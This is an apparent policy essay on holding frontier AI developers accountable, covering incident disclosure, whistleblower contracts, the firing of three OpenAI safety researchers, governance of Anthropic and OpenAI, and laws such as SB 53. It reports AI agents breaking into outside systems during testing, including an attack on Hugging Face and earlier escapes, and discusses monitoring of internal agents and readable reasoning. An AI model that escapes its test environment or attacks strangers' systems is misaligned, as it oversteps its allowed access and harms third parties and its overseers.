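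In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their models had also broken into real systems during pre-release tests. They did so only after OpenAI's case was public, so it is hard to know whether they would have disclosed this otherwise. In September OpenAI reported six further incidents. A rising count may mean that a company's agents are behaving worse, that its monitors have improved or that its managers have become more candid. Treating the company with the most reports as the most dangerous would be a mistake, because it would reward companies that don't look for incidents.

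All the big developers already knew of the danger. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment, carried out in those months, of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate without permission.

Companies have described similar events in very different words. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models "took actions that were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Anthropic wrote to Congress that its own incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked the letter back, according to Calvin's list. A badly configured test can explain how a model reached a stranger's computer, but not why it then attacked it. The letter matters more than a careless blog post would, because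 Congress was deciding whether to regulate the company.

### Reasons for withholding facts

Security is the easiest reason to accept for withholding information. A company that describes an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, and security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a problem before they publish it. This justifies delaying the details of a flaw, but it doesn't justify delaying the news that a breach happened. Hugging Face could announce that intruders had reached its data without explaining how they got in.

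Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold information, since they protect the company's income and not the public. Readers often lose very little under a compromise. OpenAI let the investigators quote only thirty passages of its agents' written reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase. But the company's income should count for less when a secret bears on whether strangers are in danger.

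The fear of speeding up rivals is harder to assess, because a method that doubles the pace of research at one company could do the same at five. McCandlish is right that this would make the danger METR describes worse. But the argument could justify hiding almost anything about a model's abilities, and it always favours the company that is ahead. One way to limit it is to separate the speed of progress from its causes. Legislators mainly need to know the speed, which gives competitors little practical help, whereas competitors could copy the causes. Anthropic roughly followed this division when it let METR publish the doubling, although its cuts also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the speed.

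A company should not be the only judge of these reasons, because it gains from secrecy. Outside evaluators can help, but they need the company's goodwill to be invited back. Wijk and colleagues admit that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Other evaluators probably feel the same pressure, but few would volunteer this.

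SB 53 lets a developer protect trade secrets, security or public safety by blacking out parts of the documents it must publish. The developer has to explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. This preserves the evidence, but the act doesn't appoint anyone to routinely compare the full text with the published version.

Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he wants legislators to read METR's full report. A committee could read the report in private, with technical advisers, and publish only its view of whether the cuts to it were justified. But if the report leaked, rivals would get the information Anthropic wanted to keep from them. A regulator with secure offices and permanent expert staff would be safer, and it could read every developer's reports instead of one company's after a scandal.

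## Employees who speak out and companies that lobby

Legislators who can't read a developer's unredacted reports can still talk to its employees, if they are free to answer. Two useful checks on a company's sincerity are whether it lets employees contradict it and whether it asks lawmakers for the rules it calls for in public.

### How a contract can keep people quiet

AI companies pay many of their researchers partly in shares, which become the employee's own ("vest") over several years. While a company is private, staff can usually sell those shares only when the company arranges a sale, which gives it power even over people who have left.

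Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to Vox reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested shares. In two cases the offer expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. One former employee found a lawyer and declined to sign. OpenAI then stopped saying it could cancel his shares and said instead that it could prevent him from selling them.

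Most people signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to AIWI (the AI Whistleblower Initiative).

Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that he was embarrassed by it and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Leaked documents made the first claim harder to believe. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, Altman had signed some of the papers that contained such provisions. The last claim is a weak defence even if it is true, because a threat can keep people quiet without being carried out. OpenAI dropped the clauses and released most former employees from them. Anthropic had also made non-disparagement agreements with some staff. A co-founder later said the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

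Confidentiality rules can silence employees even when the rules don't mention criticism. A developer has good reason to protect its designs, but nearly everything about an unreleased model is confidential, so an employee who warns about such a model often can't give any evidence.

Companies also decide what their researchers may publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced decisions about which research on AI's risks was appropriate to publish. Fortune (2024) also reported that Miles Brundage, who led a policy team there, left in October 2024 and complained of increasingly tight limits on the research he could publish. He also thought people would take his warnings more seriously if he didn't work for an AI company.

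### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

The signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account while governments did not oversee them effectively. They asked companies to do four things:

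- End agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and stop using people's shares to punish it.
- Set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- Let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

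The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee could publish a trade secret and then say the other channels had failed. The signatories partly dealt with this by agreeing that people should use an adequate anonymous channel first, once one exists. A company that wants to avoid leaks therefore has good reason to build a channel its staff trust.

The letter described no specific incident, and Platformer headlined its coverage *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Some of the signatories could have broken their contracts by answering that question.

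The next month, one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally restricted staff from speaking out about risks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. In a letter to Altman, Senator Charles Grassley (2024) asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had granted it. Requiring such permission would undermine employees' right to report the company to the government.

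### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had moved there from OpenAI earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, and he found its safety work sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He did not accuse the company of silencing him, but he had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. He suggested that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", as quoted in Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

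Coxon also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He had worked on pre-training at both companies, so he knew many of these people, and he was giving up his job when he wrote it. That makes him a better witness on this point than a chief executive with shares to sell, though he can't know what all his colleagues believe.

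*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. His reply is stronger evidence of openness than the resignation, because he still had a job to lose. But a senior scientist is hard to replace, so a junior engineer might feel less safe writing the same thing.

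### The dismissals at OpenAI

About three weeks later, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had led an influential 2025 paper that urged companies to preserve their ability to read models' written reasoning. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had signed the employees' July statement on pacing. All three had publicly expressed alarm while at OpenAI. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad he was allowed to say so.

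*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times, gives the most detailed account. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. To find the source of the leak, OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers, among others, about their contacts and had them unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, of passing on the information. Some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

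Two of them had reasons to talk to Greenblatt. Greenblatt was helping METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation. Balesni was working on a proposal for companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. He said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it.

The three say they never received a written explanation, so the reasons below come mostly from their own accounts.

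| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with a third party through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

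OpenAI replied that using Signal was not the only reason for the firings and that it had no problem with Wang's access itself. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI's public statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), mentions "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". OpenAI did not say what that breach was.

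The main dispute is whether any of the three shared confidential information. They deny it, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. It is also unclear whether OpenAI fired them partly because of their safety work. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI says it has never fired anyone for raising concerns.

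Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. Almost any company would investigate the leak of a secret design, and the three had criticised OpenAI openly without losing their jobs. They feared OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November it named METR one of its four embedded evaluators.

Other evidence favours the researchers. OpenAI removed three of the people most active in pushing for outside scrutiny, all on the same day and without written reasons. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR a narrower role in November than METR had proposed, and that the researchers' letter had warned of "much more limited access and scope". OpenAI had also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner earlier, and he says it used a pretext to do so after he took security concerns to its board. *OpenAI Fires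 Three Safety Researchers* (Mowshowitz) finds his account credible.

Both sides could be partly right. A company can enforce a real rule against people it would have forgiven if they had caused less trouble. One test would be how OpenAI treats an employee who uses Signal in the same way but never criticises the company.

The firings can discourage other employees even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Someone who doesn't know which message got Korbak fired may decide not to send any. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Mowshowitz considers this an important early test of OpenAI, which says it strongly agrees with their recommendations. The rules OpenAI gave Apollo in November for talking to staff are fairly clear but restrictive.

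OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. But it could share them privately with the three, as Balesni has invited it to do, or show the evidence to an independent person both sides trust.

### Whom the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. The Right to Warn signatories pointed out that many of the dangers they worried about were not yet illegal. California's SB 53 partly fixed this by also protecting some employees who report certain risks.

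| Protection | Who can use it | What it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Certain risks and breaches of the act | Contractors and most other staff |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Suspected lawbreaking, reported to the authorities or to someone with authority over the employee | Contractors; dangers that break no law |
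| Public-policy exceptions in about 45 states | Employees | Possibly a valid concern about a catastrophe | A court has to accept the argument |
| SEC whistleblower programme | Anyone; anonymously through a lawyer | Breaches of securities law | Dangers that don't involve misleading investors |

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The final amendment left out contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry. This is a serious gap, because developers frequently rely on contractors to attack their models and find weaknesses. California's general law doesn't cover contractors either, as the Institute for Law & AI notes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

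The definition in Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) would probably cover Korbak and Balesni, whose jobs involved safety, but probably not Coxon, who trained models. Excluding pre-training researchers makes little sense, because they may be the first to see that a new model is unusually capable. The general law would cover Coxon only if he reported what he reasonably believed to be lawbreaking, and racing towards superintelligence is not illegal.

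METR, an evaluator, is not a government agency, so general whistleblower law probably gives little protection to an employee who takes a concern there instead of to a regulator. Developers now invite evaluators in partly to hear such concerns, and legislators could protect employees' conversations with them too.

Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, is more optimistic about existing law. He argues that public-policy exceptions should already protect an AI developer with a valid concern about a catastrophe, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections*. He may be right, but an employee would have to risk their career to find out. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* similarly argues that SB 53's many qualifications will make lawsuits long and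 expensive, and that the law lacks compensatory and punitive damages. A researcher who gave up shares worth millions could win a case under it and still lose a great deal of money.

Labour law offers employees some protection against restrictive exit agreements. The National Labor Relations Board ruled that a Michigan hospital broke the law by offering severance agreements with broad non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. But Encode's *Whistleblower Protections* warns that such cases do not give employees general permission to ignore agreements they have signed.

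The California Legislature exempted whistleblower reports under SB 53 from the state's public records law. The exemption makes it harder for an employer to identify who complained, but it also means the public may never learn of a complaint unless officials act on it.

Companies could offer more protection than the law requires and tell their staff exactly what it is. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Companies* called on developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, only OpenAI had done so, after public criticism of its exit agreements. A published policy gives employees something to cite, though it doesn't prove that the company follows it, as the dispute over the three dismissals shows.

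### What companies ask lawmakers for

Employees have also complained that lobbying affects companies' research. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI after telling colleagues that his research team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to a WIRED report described by Windows Central. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, rejected the claim in an internal memo. If Cunningham is right, legislators who rely on a company's research about jobs may unknowingly be reading its lobbying material.

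A company can also influence a law by getting it amended. SB 53 is a reduced version of SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024. Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 further to address opponents' concerns, including by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They also cut the maximum fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million, the San Francisco Public Press reports. Companies that accepted the final act therefore accepted much less than its first supporters had wanted.

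Dropping the audit requirement looks odd now that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have promised outside audits in the White House Accord. A company could, without contradiction, want audits and oppose that requirement, for example because no state had yet set standards for auditors. But a voluntary audit suits a company better than a compulsory one, since it can choose the auditor and end the arrangement later.

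| Company | What it supports in public | What it has done about laws and joint pledges |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Shared safety standards and limits on capability | Opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it; signed the Accord and the Paris Call |
| Anthropic | Compulsory outside testing and a government power to block releases | Backed disclosure laws in 2025; signed the Accord and the Paris Call |
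| Google | Pacing, which Hassabis publicly endorsed | Signed the Accord but not the Paris Call |
| Meta | The controls and audits in the Accord | Opposed earlier regulation but seemed to accept SB 53; did not sign the Paris Call |

OpenAI has changed its position the most. In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the state to amend the act to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Losing control of its own agents gave OpenAI a good reason to change its mind. It also has a reason to look responsible before regulators act, and a stricter law would bind its rivals too. The request will be more convincing if OpenAI still supports the amendments when legislators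 propose specific duties and penalties.

Anthropic's positions are more consistent, because it backed disclosure laws before it called for stricter ones. Supporting those laws also required fairly little of Anthropic, which already published a safety framework. The laws may still be good, and legislators should judge them by how they affect the public. Anthropic later walked back its letter to Congress about break-ins by its own agents, and that letter is a better reason to doubt the company than its support for regulation.

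Less is clear about Google and Meta. Hassabis's endorsement of pacing required nothing of Google. Meta and OpenAI had both opposed earlier regulation but seemed to have accepted SB 53 by the time it passed, according to CPO Magazine's *California’s Pioneering AI Safety Law Forces Greater Transparency, Establishes Whistleblower Protections*. They may have come to accept regulation in general, or only found this law tolerable. Declining to sign the Paris Call is weak evidence of opposition to rules, because a company can support binding laws and still think a declaration without deadlines is pointless.

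A company's position on federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, can show whether it wants better rules or fewer. A developer might reasonably prefer one national standard to separate state laws on frontier developers, such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Its case is much weaker if it asks Congress to override those laws without imposing comparable duties.

Political donations require the same care. A company or its leaders may support a candidate for reasons unrelated to AI. But if a company calls for regulation and then pays for campaigns against the legislators who propose it, that spending is harder to explain unless the company has said which parts of their bills it objects to and what it would accept instead. If the company published its letters to lawmakers and the amendments it requests, outsiders could compare them with its public essays.

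## Boards, shareholders and laws that can enforce the duties

Only someone with power over a company's managers, such as a director, shareholder, regulator or judge, can make the company keep a promise, so catching it in an inconsistency is not enough.

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to monitor every AI agent it runs internally. In March a manager switches the monitoring off for a month to finish a training run sooner, while the company keeps telling the public that it monitors all its agents. In April an unmonitored agent breaks into a hospital's computers and does $30 million of damage.

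| Who can act | What they must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The board | Nothing, if a majority agrees | New instructions, or a new chief executive |
| Shareholders with a large enough stake | The directors failed to weigh the public benefit properly | A court order |
| Investors who lost money | A false statement that mattered to the share price, usually made knowingly or recklessly | Damages |
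| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them | An order, with fines for breaking it |
| California's attorney general | The company broke its framework or misled people about following it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| The hospital | Carelessness that caused its loss | Damages of up to $30 million |

The hospital has no claim until April. Everyone else in the table could have a case in March, but outsiders probably won't know about it unless an employee tells them.

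### What directors must weigh

Directors of an ordinary American company work for the company and its shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long term benefit of humanity", as quoted in CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026).

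The hospital's patients are among the people the company affects, but under Delaware law they can't sue the directors for ignoring them. Only shareholders can, and they would struggle to win. The law protects directors who make an informed decision and have no personal stake in it, unless no sensible person would have approved the decision. A board that discussed the monitors and decided the training run was worth the risk would probably be safe. The law also doesn't require an independent audit of the mission. CNA notes that courts have decided very few cases about these companies.

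A shareholder also needs a large enough stake to sue. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of a private public benefit corporation, but if the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. When Anthropic was private and valued at nearly $1 trillion, a 2% stake was worth about $20 billion. Its shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), so about 20,600 shares would meet the $2 million threshold. A small pension fund could now bring a case that only a few very large investors could have brought the day before.

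OpenAI's charter is stricter, requiring directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues and ignore shareholders' interests. Leaving the monitors off to save money would be much harder to defend under that rule. But OpenAI is still private, and at the $1.25 trillion valuation it is reportedly seeking, 2% of the company would cost $25 billion.

Shareholders may also be able to sue, however small their stake. Delaware courts can hold directors liable if they made no real effort to oversee a danger central to the business. In 2019 the state's supreme court let such a case proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Its board had no food safety committee. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to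 KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Having the committee makes good oversight more likely, but it also makes such a lawsuit harder to win.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that public benefit status lets directors consider the public but doesn't make them answer to it. Anthropic therefore created a trust whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company's success. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Under the original design, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

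The trust holds a single share that lets it elect a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly. It would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him.

It is uncertain whether the trust could find enough votes. According to an Associated Press account carried in La Nación, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself. Shareholders elect another three, and the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal, and the founders will probably control the committee. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) is less precise, attributing four of the seven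 seats to the trust.

So the trust can be sure of only three votes, one short of a majority. The founders have influence over the fourth partly because the trust can elect most of the board. That power leads Nasdaq to treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

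Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. Employees vote on such matters through a special class of shares, mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Many of them joined Anthropic because of its mission, so they might side with the trustees, but they would also be voting on whether to remove their own boss.

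The founders lose their special vote some time after fewer than three of them remain. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes a 90-day wait followed by a 450-day transition, while Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) puts the delay at about three years. Either way, for the next few years the trust can check the founders only if some of the founders or the directors they chose agree with it.

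### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit has more formal power. Since the company restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has had the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. Its safety and security committee can stop a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. The foundation's directors choose their own successors.

The overseers are nearly the same people as those they oversee, which weakens the oversight. At the restructuring, every foundation director, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. A foundation director who thought the company had acted recklessly would often be criticising a decision that nearly the same group had made as the company's board.

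Staff can defeat a board even when it has the legal right to act. In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. The board of any frontier developer would have to expect something similar, since the company could do little without its researchers.

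The attorneys general of Delaware and California can act where the foundation doesn't, because they supervise charities. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) reported that the attorneys general could complicate or even halt the restructuring, which they had spent months reviewing. They used that power to obtain safety terms, including the rule that directors ignore shareholders' interests on safety. Officials have the most influence over a company when it needs their permission, and OpenAI no longer needs it for the restructuring.

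### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Pursuing its mission could mean delaying or abandoning opportunities. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* noted that the company also called safety work "resource-intensive" with unclear returns, but gave no figure for what it spends.

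These warnings mostly protect directors who choose safety. An investor who loses money because Anthropic delayed a model will find it hard to claim they weren't warned. But the prospectus doesn't oblige anyone to delay a model, and Anthropic doesn't guarantee in it that the company will achieve its stated purpose. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and he took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next training run, so on that point it did more than he expected.

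Anthropic's contracts make longer delays expensive. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Four times its third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale brought in more. It could therefore afford a pause of several months, but several years of slow growth would be much harder to pay for.

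The listing on 19 November 2026 gave ordinary shareholders almost no say in how Anthropic is run, but it gave them better grounds to sue. Buyers in a public offering can recover losses if the prospectus contained an important false statement, generally without showing that the company meant to deceive. For later statements, they have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. If Anthropic were the developer with the switched-off monitors, and its shares fell when the truth came out, investors could sue over its claim that it monitored all its agents. They would recover their own losses, but the hospital would get nothing from that case.

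Listing may also make employees more independent, since they will no longer need the company to arrange share sales. Most still face a lock-up of up to 180 days, though employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. But listing may also make staff less independent if they worry that a frank warning would lower the share price and reduce their savings.

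### When a broken promise is deception

American law treats a company's false safety promise to customers much like any other false advertising, even if the company made the promise voluntarily. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. It normally presumes that explicit claims, and claims about safety, are material.

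The claim "we monitor all our agents" is explicit, so the FTC would have a reasonable case in the example. The company could reply that people choose a chatbot for its answers and don't care how the developer supervises its internal research. A claim such as "we take safety seriously" would probably be too vague to be false. A company that publicly withdrew its promise before switching off the monitors would also be fairly safe, because deception law prohibits misleading people, not changing a policy.

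For a first offence, the FTC usually gets only an order telling the company to stop. It can seek fines if the company breaks the order. In 2011 the commission charged Google with deceptively breaching users' privacy, and Google settled. A year later the FTC accused Google of violating that settlement by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser. Google paid $22.5 million, which was a record at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times, and about as much as the company took in every four hours.

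The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for unfair or deceptive acts, a senior official told ABC News the day after the White House Accord (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards and for some of their marketing material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Investigators can use these records to compare what a company advertised with what it knew. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the commission had not said whether it had found any violation when the inquiry became public. Its chairman also belongs to a White House task force that seems more interested in American leadership in AI than in regulation, which may limit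 how far he wants to take the inquiry.

### Laws written for frontier developers

SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not customers care about the subject. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their own frameworks. In the example, the company violates its framework by switching off the monitors and the rule on honesty by making the public statement. Either violation could cost it up to $1 million, even if no agent had misbehaved.

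| Law | Which developers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Those training with more than 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents, make no false statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
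| EU AI Act | Those selling models in the EU; the strictest duties usually start at 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |

The American fines are tiny for the companies they cover. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns $1 million about every eight minutes. A fine that small can still hurt if it comes with a public finding that the company lied, but it would hardly affect a manager's decision about whether to interrupt a training run. Under the European rule, a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could owe $1.5 billion.

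New York adds a permanent office within its financial regulator to oversee large developers and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The office could matter more than the deadline, because someone has to read the frameworks and ask questions before a scandal, and a busy attorney general's staff may not have time.

The European Commission has the widest powers. It can demand information, test a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a 2025 code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, but it must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

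The act has serious penalties, but its main weakness is that it applies to models a company puts on the European market. It may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research in California, even though a model's riskiest period is when it is used internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, included an unreleased model. SB 53 does cover internal use, but its penalties are very small.

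### Paying for carelessness

Negligence law needs no promise and no AI statute. The hospital has to show that the developer owed it a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care, and thereby caused its loss. American judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution is reasonable if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

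If keeping the monitors on would have cost $5 million, and switching them off added a 1 in 5 chance of $30 million in damage, the expected harm was $6 million. That is more than the monitors would have cost, so the developer was careless. If the added chance was only 1 in 10, the expected harm was $3 million and the developer might win.

The formula is least useful for AI catastrophes, where it matters most, because nobody can reliably estimate their probability. Causation may also be hard to prove, since the developer could argue that its monitors miss some attacks and would have missed this one. Courts also often refuse to compensate people who lost only money, without injury or property damage.

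Damages also provide no further deterrence once the harm exceeds what a company can pay. A company worth $1 trillion has the same financial reason to avoid a $1 trillion disaster as a $10 trillion one. Anthropic warned investors that it might be unable to insure itself against a catastrophic incident because the damages could be so large, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by IBTimes Australia.

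Florida is testing several of these ideas. In June 2026 it sued OpenAI and Altman over harm to ChatGPT's users. The suit's ten counts include negligence and strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms however careful it was (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). The state wants up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026), and the Florida Attorney General's complaint includes a request that the court hold Altman personally liable. Personal liability could change an executive's behaviour more than a fine on the company would. By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over similar harms.

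### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over what it did to strangers during testing. The other defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and up to 100 others he may name later. Bonta makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

California's first claim is that OpenAI broke the state's law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices by misleading people about how safely it tested its models and by letting agents enter other people's systems. Its second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. It argues that the danger to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

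Much depends on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face, which Bonta calls "entirely foreseeable". CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and that Bonta accuses it of ignoring or missing signs that its agents were already escaping. The complaint includes an incident in June, a month before the attack, in which OpenAI's models reached private data on Australian government websites.

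OpenAI could answer that it foresaw the general danger but not this route, since the agents used a software flaw nobody knew about. That answer would be weak if the state proved OpenAI had seen earlier escapes, because the company would then have known its agents could get out, even if it didn't know about this flaw. The state's evidence would be much weaker if OpenAI found out about the June incidents only afterwards.

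OpenAI has responded publicly that other labs have the same problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July. The comparison with other labs is the weaker defense. In a 1932 case, tugboat owners argued that hardly any tugboats carried radios that could have warned them of a storm. The court still held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be careless. That was a negligence case, so it doesn't bind a court deciding a nuisance claim, but the same reasoning easily applies. OpenAI's later improvements help it more, since a judge has less reason to order changes a company has already made.

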